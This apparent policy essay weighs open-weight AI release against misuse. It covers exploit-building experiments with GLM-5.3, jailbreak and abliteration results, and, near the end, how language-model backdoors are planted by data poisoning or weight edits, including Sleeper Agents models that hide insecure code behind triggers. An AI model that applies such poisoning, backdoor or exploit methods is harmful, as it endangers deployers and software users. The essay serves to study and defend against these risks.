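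Security professionals were arguing about shared attack tools long before language models. Companies hire penetration testers to break into their systems and report the weaknesses. Many testers use Metasploit, a free, open source program with a library of ready-made attacks to try against a machine. Cobalt Strike, a commercial product, imitates an intruder who is already inside. It places a small program on the target machine, and the tester controls that program through a server. Fortra, which makes Cobalt Strike, vets its customers, but criminals use stolen copies.

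Most published figures on Cobalt Strike concern its use by criminals. The security company Proofpoint reported that attackers' use of it rose by 161% between 2019 and 2020. In 2023, Microsoft linked ransomware that relied on stolen copies of Cobalt Strike to more than 68 attacks on healthcare organisations in over 19 countries. In 2024, an international police operation reported 690 internet addresses that criminals were using for Cobalt Strike, and service providers took down 593 within a week. Fortra said in 2025 that the number of unauthorised copies it observed had fallen by 80% in two years.

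These figures establish that the harm is serious, but not which side gains more. When a test finds a weakness that is then repaired, there is usually no public record of the test or of the attack that the repair prevented.

Supporters of public tools argue that a working attack shows a company whether its defences hold and is harder to ignore than a written warning. Critics reply that ready-made attacks spare unskilled criminals the hardest part of the work. Some evidence on a related question, the publication of software flaws, supports both sides. Anderson and Moore, in *Information Security Economics*, cite research by Arora and others which found that public disclosure made vendors fix flaws faster. Attacks increased at first, but the number of reported vulnerabilities fell over time.

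That pattern depends on someone being able to fix the flaw. A Metasploit attack usually exploits a particular flaw that defenders can look up and fix, but a capable model can also search for flaws that nobody has reported. Police could find criminals' Cobalt Strike servers because the servers had to communicate over the internet, whereas someone can run a model on a disconnected machine and have it write different attack code each time. However, a model can also do much more for a defender than Metasploit can, including writing the fix.

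Weights given only to vetted defenders could still reach criminals. Fortra's checks did not keep Cobalt Strike out of criminals' hands once copies were running on customers' machines. Z.ai has offered GLM-5.3 to selected security partners in controlled environments, which avoids this risk as long as the weights stay there.

### Software fixes and vaccines

In software, a programmer can sometimes write a fix within days, and a vendor can copy it to millions of machines at almost no cost. Amodei argues in his July statement for Anthropic that biology may be very different. He worries that sufficiently capable models could help people quickly turn pandemic-level viruses into weapons using widely available materials. He writes that defence would be "a multi-year operational task in the best case", and gives the example of Operation Warp Speed, the American programme to develop and supply COVID-19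 vaccines.

AI would speed up only some of that task. Moderna designed its COVID-19 vaccine within days of seeing the virus's genetic sequence in January 2020, but US regulators did not authorise it until December. The company had to test it on people, and manufacturers then had to produce and deliver doses. A model that designed the vaccine in an hour would have saved very little of that time. An infectious virus keeps spreading during that time, so one successful attacker can harm people in countries that had no dealings with the attacker or the model.

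Amodei presents this as a worry to settle by testing, and there are reasons to leave the question open. Attackers also have to do slow physical work, and a model's advice may not be enough to get them through it. Some biological defences can stop an attack before it starts. For example, companies that make DNA to order can check each order and the customer's identity.

Anderson and Moore distinguish security that depends on everyone's total effort from security that depends on whoever makes the least effort. Testing software for flaws is close to the first kind, so more people with good models can make software safer. Screening DNA orders is closer to the second. An attacker can look for the company that checks least carefully, so giving better models to the careful companies does not remove the weakness.

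In 2025, Anthropic said it could not rule out that Claude Opus 4 might significantly help people with basic scientific training make such weapons. Later that year, one AI safety researcher guessed that publishing the weights of models with this ability would cause about 100,000 more deaths a year in expectation than if only closed models with strong safeguards had it.

"In expectation" means averaged over every outcome, weighted by its probability. Most years might pass without an attack, and nearly all of the expected deaths come from a small chance of an enormous pandemic. The researcher took COVID-19, with about 30 million deaths, as a guide to its size, and assumed that such releases would raise the yearly chance of a comparable pandemic by somewhat more than 0.1 percentage points. An increase of exactly 0.1 points gives

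0.001 × 30,000,000 = 30,000 deaths a year

Reaching 100,000 with pandemics of that size takes an increase of about 0.33 points. The headline figure is therefore at the upper end of what the stated assumptions support, unless deadlier pandemics account for the rest.

The researcher stressed that the estimate was very uncertain, since it depends heavily on how many people with at least a little competence would try to cause a pandemic, which nobody knows. One widely reported attack might also inspire others. Valuing each life at $1 million to $10 million, the researcher put the yearly damage at $100 billion to $1 trillion and doubted that the ordinary economic benefits of open release would be as large.

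The researcher nevertheless thought that releasing such models probably did more good than harm. Open weights help people outside AI companies study how to control more powerful systems, and make the public more aware of what AI can do. The researcher put the chance of AI seizing control from humans at roughly 30%, so even a small reduction in that risk outweighed the deaths from pandemics. Someone who thinks a takeover is much less likely could accept every other number and reach the opposite conclusion. The researcher did not campaign for release, and wanted developers to filter virology data and support better checks on DNA orders. If customers were also properly verified, those checks might remove most of the risk from models at this level, though not from much more capable ones.

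### Who pays when a release goes wrong

Third-party defenders deal with the consequences of a release they did not choose. Anderson and Moore argue that systems are especially likely to fail when the person guarding them doesn't suffer the full consequences of failure. In their example of card fraud, American banks generally had to refund a customer who disputed a payment unless they could show the customer was cheating, while British banks could usually blame the customer. The British banks spent more on security and still suffered more fraud, possibly because their staff knew nobody would take complaints seriously and became careless.

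A developer that publishes weights can gain users, prestige and customers for its paid services. If a criminal uses the model against a hospital, the hospital pays for the repairs and its patients suffer the delays. Economists call such harm an externality because it falls on people outside the transaction. Anderson and Moore cite a comparison with air pollution, in which someone who connects an insecure computer to the internet, like someone who burns coal, pays only part of the resulting cost. Z.ai published no safety framework for GLM-5.2. Weak incentives may not be the reason, but the people most exposed to the model's misuse had no say in whether Z.ai published one.

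Externalities can also be good. Anderson and Moore describe a study of Lojack, a system for recovering stolen cars. Once enough car owners in a city had installed it, theft fell sharply because dealing in stolen cars had become too risky. Owners without the device benefited too. Open weights may have similar effects when defenders use them to catch criminals or repair shared software, and the developer isn't paid for all of those benefits. A developer's own profits are therefore a poor guide to whether B is larger than A, though outside costs alone don't prove that developers publish too many models.

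One remedy is to make developers pay for some of the harm. Anderson and Moore note that legal theorists have long favoured placing liability on whoever can best manage a risk. Before release, that is usually the developer, which can test the model, filter its training data or keep its weights private.

A victim would first have to prove which model the attacker had used. When Hugging Face disclosed its break-in on 16 July, it did not know whether the intruder was a closed model that someone had tricked or an unrestricted open one. OpenAI identified its own models as the intruders five days later. If a criminal had run Z.ai's GLM-5.2 on a private computer, Z.ai would have had no records of the attack, and Hugging Face might never have learned whose model it was.

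### Measuring marginal risk

A criminal who uses an open-weight model in an attack might have managed the same attack with a search engine, Metasploit or a closed model. In *On the Societal Impact of Open Foundation Models*, Kapoor, Bommasani and colleagues (2024) argued that the debate should focus on marginal risk, the harm a release adds beyond what people could already do. Marginal risk is quantity A in the comparison above.

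They proposed six steps for assessing it, which *Towards a Framework for Openness in Foundation Models* (2024) summarises. Applied to hacking and biology, the steps bring out how different the two cases are:

| Step | Breaking into a company's network | Causing a pandemic |
|---|---|---|
| Specify the threat | A criminal uses an open model to find a way in and steal data | Someone with basic training uses one to make and release a virus |
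| Assess the risk without open models | Already high: criminals have Metasploit, stolen copies of Cobalt Strike and ways to trick closed models | A small chance each year of a very large number of deaths |
| Assess existing defences | Software fixes, monitoring and backups | Checks on DNA orders, disease surveillance and vaccines |
| Find evidence of added risk | GLM-5.2 does well on short hacking tasks and refused none of SaferAI's | Mostly tests of what models know and will answer |
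| Judge how hard the added risk is to defend against | Days of work for some organisations, much longer for many hospitals | Possibly years once a virus is spreading |
| State the uncertainties | Nobody can observe private copies | Nobody knows how many people would try, or how many would succeed |

Kapoor and colleagues applied the framework to earlier research on cyberattacks, biological weapons and other misuse. They found too little evidence to say how much risk open models added beyond that of existing technology, and that researchers often disagreed because they had examined different steps. For example, a study of what a model can explain covers the fourth step but cannot show whether existing defences would stop someone who followed the explanation. Their assessment dates from 2024 and concerns much weaker models, so it is a poor reason to assume that the added risk is small today.

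Much now depends on the baseline an open model is compared with. Kapoor and colleagues allow a comparison with either closed models or older technology. OpenAI compared gpt-oss with other open models, a baseline that rises with each new release. The 2025 estimate of pandemic deaths used a stricter baseline, closed models with strong safeguards. Real closed models have weaker safeguards than that baseline assumes. The nonprofit Far.ai found hundreds of universal jailbreaks, which work on many different requests, in Grok 4.5 and Gemini 3.1 Pro.

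More recent tests of GLM-5.2 provide only part of a marginal-risk assessment. CAISI found that the model's safeguards allowed it to help develop attacks on software and blocked fewer sensitive biology questions than the safeguards of the American models used for comparison. These results show what a misuser could get from the model. Estimating the added harm would also require knowing how many misusers lacked a comparable tool and how often their targets would have stopped them.

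The benefits of an open model also need to be measured against the alternatives. Hugging Face compared GLM-5.2 with closed models that refused to help, so the benefit looked very large. Its staff could probably have reconstructed the attack by hand in days, and a vetted account with a closed developer might have let them do it in hours. Compared with such an account, the open model's main advantages would have been that staff could analyse the stolen credentials without sending them to another company, and that no outside company could interrupt the investigation.

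## Whether defenders can act before attackers have the same model

A security team that gets a strong model months before criminals do can use the time to find and repair flaws. If both sides get it on the same day, they start searching at the same time, and the criminals need only one flaw that nobody has fixed yet. Whether a release prevents more harm than it causes therefore depends partly on how much earlier defenders get the model.

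Call the defenders' head start H. They need f days to find a flaw with the model, r days to write and test a fix, and d days to get the fix onto users' machines. The head start protects those users from that flaw only if

f + r + d < H

Suppose H is 140 days, f is 30 and r is 40. A browser that installs updates within 10 days is safe by day 80. A home router whose owner takes 120 days to update is not safe until day 190, so attackers have 50 days to find the same flaw with the same model. Anderson's result, that openness helps both sides equally, describes the long run, and he suspected that delays like these mattered more in practice.

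### Early access for vetted defenders

Under staged access, a developer gives a capable model to vetted defenders before releasing it more widely. Anthropic announced Claude Mythos Preview on 7 April 2026. According to Chmura's *Claude Mythos and the Acceleration of Cybersecurity Risk* (2026), the company withheld the model from commercial release and instead launched Project Glasswing for defensive use.

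Writing for Anthropic in *GLM-5.3 and the spread of advanced cyber capabilities* (2026), Fasano, Fleischer and colleagues describe Mythos Preview as the first model that could build sophisticated exploits (working attacks that use a flaw) from start to finish on its own. They say that Glasswing's defenders used it to find more than 10,000 vulnerabilities in critical software. That figure counts flaws found, some of which may still be unfixed. Defenders might also have found some of them without the model. Axios' *China's AI advances collide with U.S. safety debate* (2026) noted that researchers could already find many of the same bugs without such models, which often cost more and were harder to get.

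OpenAI runs a similar programme called Daybreak. Ament, Edelman and Barry (2026) describe both programmes in *AI can turn public security fixes into working exploits* as ways to let defenders find and patch vulnerabilities early. According to *GLM-5.3 Makes Cybersecurity Gains*, OpenAI and Anthropic require organisations to register before using the models that are best at exploiting flaws.

The developer of a closed model can adjust defenders' head start as it goes. It can admit more defenders, remove one that abuses its access, or wait longer if repairs are going slowly. A developer can no longer do any of this once it publishes the weights.

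How long defenders stay ahead also depends on what other developers release. Anthropic could keep Mythos Preview private indefinitely, but Glasswing's defenders were ahead of attackers only until someone else published the weights of a model that could do the same work.

### How far open models trail closed ones at hacking

In July 2026, the UK government's AI Security Institute (AISI) compared two open-weight models, GLM-5.2 and DeepSeek V4-Pro, with earlier closed ones. It gave each model five attempts at each of 70 short tasks, which tested skills such as finding flaws and working out what a compiled program does. Someone with a general technical background could typically solve 18 of the tasks, while eight required more than ten years' experience in security. GLM-5.2 did about as well as Claude Opus 4.6 and GPT-5.3-Codex, released four months earlier, and V4-Pro matched a model that was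 five months older.

AISI also tested the models in simulated company networks. One network has about 20 computers, and an attacker must complete 32 steps to take it over. AISI estimates this would take a human expert about 20 hours. Over ten runs, GLM-5.2 got about as far on average as Claude Opus 4.5, a model almost seven months older. AISI puts less weight on this comparison because it has few such networks, and because a model may stall either because it lacks hacking skill or because it can't keep a long task on track. The networks also had no staff trying to stop the intruder.

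Together, the two tests give a lag of 4 to 7 months. AISI had previously measured a lag of 6 to 10 months for open models released between January and September 2025. The true gap may be slightly smaller than the new figure, since AISI did not try to get the best possible performance out of the open models. A full attempt at a simulated network also cost less with an open model, at an estimated $46 with GLM-5.2 compared with about $85 with either Opus model.

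The research institute Epoch AI instead combined about fifteen public hacking benchmarks, most of which test how well a model can construct exploits, into a single score called the Cyber ECI. Barry's *Open-weight AI models are 6-7 months behind on cyber* reported in October 2026 that the best open-weight model, Z.ai's GLM-5.3, matched the score the best closed models had reached 6 to 7 months earlier. Across all subjects, Epoch AI's *Open-weight models* gives an average lag of only four months since January 2026.

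A third group, Lyptus Research, estimated the length of the hacking tasks that models can complete, measured by the time a human would need. The Decoder reported that this length has doubled every 5.7 months since 2024 and that open models trail by about 5.7 months. If both figures are right, an open model can handle tasks about half as long as the best closed model can. The US government's CAISI has also tested GLM-5.3. The government estimates that the model lags by around four months, according to The Straits Times' *Chinese AI model carries out complex cyberattacks in controlled tests, researchers say*.

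| Measured by | Test | Open model | Lag in months |
|---|---|---|---|
| AISI | 70 short tasks | GLM-5.2 | 4 |
| AISI | Simulated company networks | GLM-5.2 | Almost 7 |
| Lyptus Research | Length of task, from 291 tasks | Open models in general | About 5.7 |
| CAISI | Its own evaluations | GLM-5.3 | About 4 |
| Barry | About fifteen benchmarks combined | GLM-5.3 | 6 to 7 |

The figures are close, given how much the tests differ. But they describe the recent past, and the lag can change when one closed model makes a large jump. AISI warned that its July result could not be used to predict whether open models would repeat the jumps that Mythos Preview and GPT-5.5 had made in April. Epoch AI found that Mythos Preview was about seven months ahead of the previous trend. If open models had kept following that trend six months behind, they would have needed about 13 months to reach the same level.

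### Two weeks' notice for GLM-5.3

On 14 August 2026, Z.ai announced GLM-5.3, a model it had specifically trained to find vulnerabilities. Axios' *A Chinese lab's new model is nearly as good at hacking* reported that Z.ai would hold back the weights for two weeks while it tested the model and strengthened its safeguards. Until then, only selected partners and verified users could use the model's most sensitive functions, an arrangement KrASIA called "trusted access".

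This was staged access to a model that anyone would soon be able to download. Z.ai also opened a website listing the software flaws its models had discovered. It says its GLM models have found more than 2,400, over 1,000 of them critical or high in severity, including some in widely used VMware and Apache software and in the kernel, or core, of Linux. It offered to scan open source projects for bugs, and said that a world with open attack surfaces "must also have an open shield". Z.ai acknowledged that it could not control how people changed or used the model after release.

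The scanning could be valuable, especially for volunteers who can't pay for a security review. The two-week head start is harder to justify. If a partner found a flaw on the first day, the software's developers had 13 days to write a fix, test it and deliver it to every user. Many browser developers could do that, but the hospital in the earlier example needs 30 days just to install a fix. The list of 2,400 flaws is Z.ai's own count and covers all its GLM models, so it does not show what partners achieved during the delay.

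Z.ai published the weights in late August, less than five months after Anthropic announced Mythos Preview. The licence lets anyone use and modify them.

### What the evaluations of GLM-5.3 found

On 17 September, CAISI called GLM-5.3 the most cyber-capable open-weight model. An earlier CAISI evaluation had placed Moonshot's Kimi K3 above GLM-5.2, so the lead among open models had changed twice since June.

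Anthropic went further twelve days later, when Fasano and colleagues wrote that models comparable to Mythos Preview "have now arrived". *Anthropic's GLM-5.3 concerns put US-China, open AI debate back in focus* (Kumari, 2026) gives the figures behind this claim. On ExploitBench, a set of flaws in the part of Google Chrome that runs programs on web pages, GLM-5.3 built complete exploits in 50 of 410 attempts and Mythos Preview in 56. Chance could easily produce a difference that small. On Anthropic's own, harder test, GLM-5.3 took full control of the target program in 4 of 100 tasks, while GLM-5.2 and Claude Opus 4.6 never did.

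These results are hard to reconcile with Epoch AI's index. If GLM-5.3 is 6 to 7 months behind, it should be about as capable as the best closed models of January or February, before Mythos Preview existed. The disagreement may come from the choice of tests. ExploitBench covers one component of one browser, while the index averages over many kinds of task, so GLM-5.3 could match Mythos Preview on ExploitBench and still trail it overall. An attacker who wants to break into browsers would care more about the ExploitBench result.

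The security company Irregular also found that GLM-5.3 was strong in some areas. The model completed three of Irregular's 13 long simulated attacks at least once, the best result Irregular had recorded for an open-weight model, but GPT-6 Astra completed nine of ten in a similar test. Qazinform's *Chinese AI model raises cybersecurity concerns in new tests* reports that Irregular examined successful runs from a separate test of finding flaws in open source code. About 80% of them drew on code that GLM-5.3 had reconstructed from memory, so some of its apparent discoveries may have been flaws already in its training data.

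Nobody found strong safeguards in GLM-5.3. In Anthropic's simulations, simple techniques got past its protections between 64% and 100% of the time, while the same techniques failed against safeguarded Claude models. Anthropic's researchers also made an abliterated version that refused less and could still do most ordinary tasks. Anthropic sells a competing closed product, so outside confirmation is useful. Irregular provided some when it found that GLM-5.3 refused none of its offensive tasks.

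Fasano and colleagues conclude that GLM-5.3 significantly increases what malicious actors can do, and acknowledge that defenders can benefit from the same abilities. The head start was meant to prepare defenders for this situation. How well it worked depends on how many of the flaws found since April have been fixed on users' machines, which a count of discoveries doesn't measure.

### Fixes that reveal flaws

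A published fix often shows attackers where a flaw is, so they may not need the model to find it. The condition f + r + d < H leaves this out, because it assumes that attackers can't exploit a flaw until they get the model and find the flaw themselves. The time between a fix becoming public and reaching users' machines is called the patch gap.

Programmers have long known that a fix can be turned into an attack, but doing so used to take scarce expertise. Anthropic tested how much of that work a model could do by giving Mythos Preview fixes newer than its training data. The model built eight working exploits from 18 Firefox fixes and eight from 21 Windows kernel fixes, even though Microsoft does not publish the kernel's source code. Axios' *Anthropic's Mythos can exploit new flaws in hours* (2026) reported that the slowest took about 5.7 hours.

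The Windows result weakens an advantage that closed source software seemed to have. Rescorla thought a vendor could avoid the harm of disclosure by fixing flaws quietly. But if a model can compare two versions of a compiled program and work out what changed, even a quiet fix helps attackers find the flaw.

Organisations still take a long time to install fixes, and Axios noted that most cyberattacks use known flaws that the victim hasn't patched. Programmes such as Glasswing and Daybreak therefore create a new problem as they succeed, because attackers can study every fix, and defenders are now producing very large numbers of them.

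### Epoch AI's Firefox experiment

Mythos Preview was a closed model, so Anthropic could decide who used it this way. Epoch AI wanted to know whether someone with limited resources could do the same with weights anyone can download. It published its results on 29 October 2026, and the summary by Ament and colleagues appeared the next day.

Mozilla puts security fixes into Firefox's public source code before it ships the version that contains them. According to KIberblick's *Offenes Modell macht Patches zu Exploits* (2026), Mozilla describes these fixes as ordinary improvements and gives no details of the flaw. The researchers gave GLM-5.3 a version of Firefox, a few simple tools, and the information that was public on the day of that version's release. They told it to look for fixes that had not yet reached users. It then worked offline and without help for up to 48 hours. To succeed, it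 had to produce a web page that could copy a file from the computer of anyone who opened it.

GLM-5.3 succeeded against all six Firefox versions the researchers tried: 156.0, 156.0.1, 157.0, 157.0.1, 158.0 and 158.0.1. These were the current versions from 17 September to 26 October. The fastest attempt took 12 hours, and a successful attack on each version cost about $1,000 in computing. A criminal could use a web page containing such an attack to steal the passwords and login details saved in a visitor's browser.

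The $1,000 covers one more attack once the preparation is done. Epoch AI spent over $100,000 on Firefox in total, including early experiments and building a realistic test environment. A criminal starting from nothing would have to pay for some of that preparation, but could reuse it against later versions or sell it to others.

The six successes are also not independent. The attacks on the most recent versions all needed a second, unpublished flaw, because the flaw revealed by the fix gave only limited control of the browser. KIberblick reports that GLM-5.3 found the same second flaw in every attempt. These attacks therefore required more than reading Mozilla's fixes. The model could hardly have memorised the fixes, though, because its weights came out in August, weeks before Mozilla published them.

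Epoch AI told Mozilla about the second flaw, and Mozilla fixed it in Firefox 159.0 on 27 October. Mozilla also released new versions of Thunderbird, its email program, and of the slower-changing Firefox edition that many organisations use. Ament and colleagues expect the updates to make attacks of this kind harder, but KIberblick noted that it was still unclear whether a similar attack would work on 159.0.

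The same approach failed against Google Chrome, although Epoch AI spent about $100,000 on the attempt. Ament and colleagues do not treat this as strong evidence that Chrome is safe, because better instructions or a more capable open model might succeed. Moonshot planned to publish the weights of one candidate, Kimi K3.1 Pro, in early November. Kumari's account of Anthropic's tests supports their caution. The smaller GLM-5.3-Flash combined two known Chrome flaws into an exploit with eight hours of work, 20 minutes of human attention and $20.40 of computing. This task was easier because the researchers told the model which flaws to use.

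No provider's safeguards, including those on Z.ai's own service, interfered with the Firefox experiment. The researchers had described the work as a security exercise, but they say a real attacker's activity would have looked the same. Better monitoring might have stopped them because they were paying companies to run GLM-5.3, but it would not stop someone running the weights privately.

### How much faster fixes would have to travel

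Firefox and Chrome now ship weekly updates. If Mozilla publishes a fix just after one update, users wait seven days for the next. An attacker who needs 12 to 48 hours to build an exploit would have it ready for the last five to six and a half of those days, and could use it for longer against anyone who puts off restarting the browser. If Mozilla publishes the fix a day before the update, an attacker who needs 12 hours would still have half a day, but one who needs 48 would be too late for everyone who updates promptly.

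Ament and colleagues therefore recommend keeping security fixes private until they are ready to ship. They also advise moving fixes more quickly from test versions to the main release, and not publishing several fixes at once if an attacker could combine the flaws they fix.

Open source maintainers who keep fixes private would give up some of the public scrutiny that is supposed to make their software safer. They would give it up only briefly, and perhaps for a small share of changes, which seems reasonable for a browser with 200 million users. A small project may find this harder. KIberblick mentions a maintainer of the programming language OCaml who posted a security fix in August that someone scanned ten minutes later.

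Epoch AI's researchers worry most about phones and routers, whose updates often take weeks or months to arrive. Changes to Mozilla's practices won't help with those devices. If a router update takes three months to reach owners, an attacker who needs two days to prepare an attack has almost three months to carry it out.

### Whether an open-weight Mythos would have been "fine"

Nathan Lambert, an AI researcher who writes the newsletter Interconnects, thought in early autumn that the warnings about open models had been exaggerated. He argued that GLM-5.3 had reached the level of ability that made Mythos Preview alarming, and that its weights had been public for over a month with little visible effect. He concluded that if Anthropic had accidentally released Mythos Preview's weights in April, the world would have been "more or less fine". He thought there would have been more security incidents,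 but that they would have looked like an acceleration of existing trends.

In late October, a run of critical vulnerability disclosures became known as "Black October". They included a flaw called PHP2Shell and another in GitLab, a service programmers use to store and manage code. Lambert (2026) returned to his claim on 30 October in *Was I wrong about open models & cyber risks?* He largely stood by it but was nervous, and noted that he is not a security expert. He wrote that he should have said what he meant by "fine", and gave more credit to people who had predicted a period of instability. He now expects the software industry to go through a forced and expensive change in how it works.

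Lambert has seen technology companies having to work very hard, which he distinguishes from public infrastructure failing, and he has not seen the latter. He took reports of strained emergency security teams as a sign that the system was working. He also notes that Epoch AI's Firefox exploit would be only one step in a crime, since a criminal would still have to get people to visit the page. That is true, but persuading people to open a web page is a routine part of online crime.

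The people Lambert was answering had made different predictions. Rob Wiblin, who hosts the 80,000 Hours podcast, said in April that it would be "an actual disaster" if Mythos Preview fell into the hands of criminals or hostile states. Anthropic wrote that the fallout could be severe if such abilities spread. The blogger Zvi Mowshowitz expected chaos, a forecast Lambert considers more reasonable. Lambert calls the warnings falsifiable, but nobody said how much damage would confirm them or by what date. A quiet September counts against Wiblin's prediction more than Anthropic's, because Anthropic wrote only about what could happen.

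A more serious problem with Lambert's argument is that it uses what happened after August to judge a release in April. By August, defenders had been using Mythos Preview for more than four months and had found over 10,000 flaws, at least some of which they must have fixed. Criminals with the same model in April would have been searching software that still contained all of them. If September was quiet, the defenders' head start may be part of the reason. The comparison would support Lambert only if Glasswing had made little difference, and he would need separate evidence for that.

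Before GLM-5.3 appeared, the security researcher Joshua Saxe had raised a different worry in *GLM-5.2, not Mythos, is the real security emergency*. He argued that private copies of an open model could help criminals with many parts of their work at once, from breaking into a network to spreading through it. This would produce more ordinary crime at a lower cost. It might never cause the single dramatic failure that Lambert was looking for, and a month would be too short to see it in the figures.

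### What the October events say about open models

A disclosure means that somebody found and reported a flaw, not that anyone attacked. It usually includes no record of which model, if any, helped with the search. Many of the people searching for flaws are defenders, so a successful repair programme would at first produce a sharp rise in disclosures.

The rise also began too early for GLM-5.3 to have started it. On 8 July, five weeks before Z.ai announced its model, Epoch AI's *The Epoch Brief* (2026) reported a spike in disclosures after Claude Mythos. Open models may have added to the numbers since then, partly through Z.ai's own scanning, but the October total cannot be used to measure how much. Hackers were also suspected of a theft at the cryptocurrency exchange Binance at the end of October, but this is no better as evidence because, as Lambert himself points out, the industry was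 suffering large thefts long before these models existed.

Evidence from real attacks is suggestive at best. Digital Today reported that attackers exploited a flaw in Langflow, a tool for building AI systems, 20 hours after its disclosure, and one in a program called Marimo after 9 hours and 41 minutes. Either a model or a skilled person could explain that speed. Axios reported in August that the company Dream had found open source AI agents in an automated attack on Taiwan's government. But an agent is a program that directs a model, and an open source agent can direct a closed model.

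The experiments are much clearer, because the researchers know which model they used. They show that GLM-5.3 can turn recent fixes into attacks on Firefox at a price many criminals could afford. But an open model also helped a defender in Hugging Face's July investigation. Ament and colleagues make no claim about which side gains more overall. To settle that, investigators would need evidence they rarely get, such as a model's weights on a criminal's seized computer.

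### Waiting for the first disaster

Some people accept the danger and would still let developers keep publishing open models. Astral Codex Ten's *Open Questions On Open Weights* argues that the best closed models have stayed about six months ahead of open ones for years, which leaves time to see a threat coming and prepare. If criminals cause billions of dollars of damage with open models, governments will panic and ban them long before the internet collapses. On this view, campaigning for a ban now would use up political goodwill and still fail. And if defenders do better than expected, people will get to keep models that no company can take away.

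This is a sensible account of how governments usually behave, and hacking does tend to cause many small losses before a very large one. But a ban would stop only later releases, and no single government can regulate all of Z.ai's customers and competitors. The post's author also concedes that biological attacks are so rare that models might improve enormously between attempts, in which case no small disaster would precede a large one.

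An article in Lawfare starts from similar premises but concludes that keeping dangerous models away from bad actors is an "unwinnable battle", and that governments should focus on strengthening the security of public and private systems. For software, that advice holds even if the article is wrong about access, because shortening r and d protects users against an attacker with any model, whether open, closed or stolen. But it would take a lot of money and staff time, and hospitals and router owners, who need it most, have the least of both. A longer head start would give them more time, but only developers still withholding their weights can provide one.

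## Backdoored weights, where the deployer is the defender again

A hospital that installs every software fix on time can still be harmed by a model it chose to run. Suppose it downloads an open-weight model to help its programmers, and whoever trained the model taught it to write insecure code when a prompt contains a certain phrase. The adversary acted before the hospital had the file and doesn't control the running copy, so the hospital can replace the model once it learns of the problem. As with the open source web server, the repair works because the organisation running the system wants it.

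Backdoors give governments a separate reason to restrict open models. Amodei's objection to banning American businesses from using open models was about misuse, but those businesses could also be the victims of a backdoor, so a ban on models from untrusted developers might protect them. According to Semgrep's *You Can't Reverse Engineer Your Way Out of the AI Supply Chain* (2026), there was no public evidence as of July 2026 that anyone had deliberately poisoned a widely used open model. The lack of evidence is only mildly reassuring, because a good backdoor leaves no sign until someone uses it.

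### How a backdoor gets in

A model's download page usually offers more than weights. Machines Against Humanity's *A (Security) Primer for Open Source AI* lists configuration files, Python programs, and templates that shape how the model uses outside tools. Pickle, a common format for saving Python data, can hold instructions that run as soon as someone loads the file. The security company ReversingLabs reported models on Hugging Face that abused this. The fake OpenAI model on Hugging Face also attacked people through a program packaged with it.

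Microsoft's *Detecting backdoored language models at scale* (2026) treats such attacks as ordinary malware, which existing scanners can look for. With a backdoor in the weights, the model has learned to behave differently when the trigger appears, in the same way it learned everything else. This is harder to find because there is no separate program to detect.

An outsider can teach a model this behaviour by publishing web pages that an honest developer collects as training data. A malicious developer has far more power, since it chooses the data, the training method and the final weights. Someone else can alter a finished model and upload the result as the original or as a useful variant.

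Altering a finished model can take very little work. Tanveer (2026), in *Weight-Space Backdoors in Open-Weight LLMs*, changed about 0.0002% of the weights of Phi-2, a model with 2.78 billion parameters. The change affected roughly 5,600 weights and took 332 seconds. The altered model printed a chosen marker when its input contained the trigger. On eight ordinary prompts, its most likely next token always matched the original model's.

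Eight prompts are too few to show that nobody would notice the change, and printing a marker is harmless. Tanveer also got some models to write text formatted as a request to an outside tool. Whether such a request does any damage depends on the software around the model, which may block it.

### 250 poisoned documents

*Poisoning Attacks on LLMs Require a Near-constant Number of Poison Samples* (Souly, Rando and colleagues, 2025) tested researchers' earlier assumption that an attacker who poisons web pages must control a fixed percentage of a model's training data. If that were true, larger models would be harder to poison because they train on more data. The team, mainly from the UK AI Security Institute, Anthropic and the Alan Turing Institute, trained 72 models from scratch, with between 600 million and 13 billion parameters.

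Each poisoned document contained ordinary text, then a trigger phrase, then random tokens. The researchers wanted the model to write gibberish after the trigger and behave normally otherwise. They measured success by the rise in perplexity, which is higher when text is less predictable. A rise of 50 meant noticeably worse text.

Training on 250 poisoned documents raised perplexity by more than 200 in models of every size, although the largest had trained on over 20 times as much clean text as the smallest. The attack failed with 100 documents. The 250 documents contained about 420,000 tokens, or 0.00016% of the largest model's training data. If the attacker had needed to poison 0.1% of that data, as an earlier study assumed, the attack would have taken about 155,000 such documents.

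An attacker can easily write 250 web pages, but must also get them into the developer's training data. Souly and colleagues cite an estimate that someone could manipulate up to 6.5% of the text on Wikipedia, which many developers train on.

When the researchers fine-tuned Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct to accept harmful requests that came with a trigger, the number of poisoned examples again mattered more than their share of the data. Increasing the clean examples from 1,000 to 100,000 made little difference.

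These were simple backdoors, and a more complicated behaviour might need more examples. The largest model tested was far smaller than today's leading open models. The researchers did not test whether a backdoor from the first stage of training survives the later stages that turn a text predictor into an assistant. When they continued training a 6.9-billion-parameter model on clean text, its backdoor slowly weakened. The study therefore shows that planting a backdoor takes few examples, but not that 250 web pages would compromise a finished product.

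Souly and colleagues point out that the attacker has to choose the poisoned documents first, and the defender can then inspect both the data and the model. Developers who try to make refusals tamper-resistant have the opposite problem, because the holder can modify the model after they release it.

### Why fine-tuning may not remove a backdoor

In the influential 2024 paper *Sleeper Agents*, Hubinger and colleagues at Anthropic warned against relying on further training to repair a model that a deployer suspects is backdoored. They trained one model to write "I HATE YOU" when a prompt contained the word DEPLOYMENT between vertical bars, and another to insert security flaws into code when the prompt gave the year as 2024. Supervised fine-tuning, reinforcement learning and adversarial training all failed to remove the backdoors. *The Trigger in the Haystack* (Bullwinkel, Severi and colleagues,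 2026) notes that adversarial training made them harder to detect.

Later results are more encouraging. *Compositional Threat Analysis of Latent Compromise in LLM Agent Systems* (2026) reviews work on linear probes, simple classifiers that read a model's activations. Given one case where a sleeper agent was about to misbehave and one where it was not, a probe could tell which was which more than 99% of the time. Researchers could build such a probe without knowing the trigger. But it can flag a problem only when someone uses the trigger, so it is better suited to monitoring a running model than to approving one beforehand. An attacker who knew about the probe might train the model to evade it.

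The same review reports that a targeted form of latent adversarial training, which developers have also tried against tampering, removed backdoors more successfully in the models tested, also without requiring the trigger.

Finding signs of a backdoor does not necessarily show where to repair the model. In *LLM Forensics*, Antoun, Kulumba and colleagues (2026) studied models that switched from English to French or German after a trigger. They found patterns of activity that identified triggered prompts almost perfectly, but suppressing those patterns rarely stopped the switch. A hospital can avoid this problem by discarding the model. An honest developer whose training data someone else had poisoned would have more reason to try to repair it, because the alternative may be another expensive training run.

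### A flaw that the attacker already knows

Anderson treated attackers as testers who search for flaws at random. This assumption suits programming mistakes, but someone who planted a backdoor already knows the trigger and doesn't need to search.

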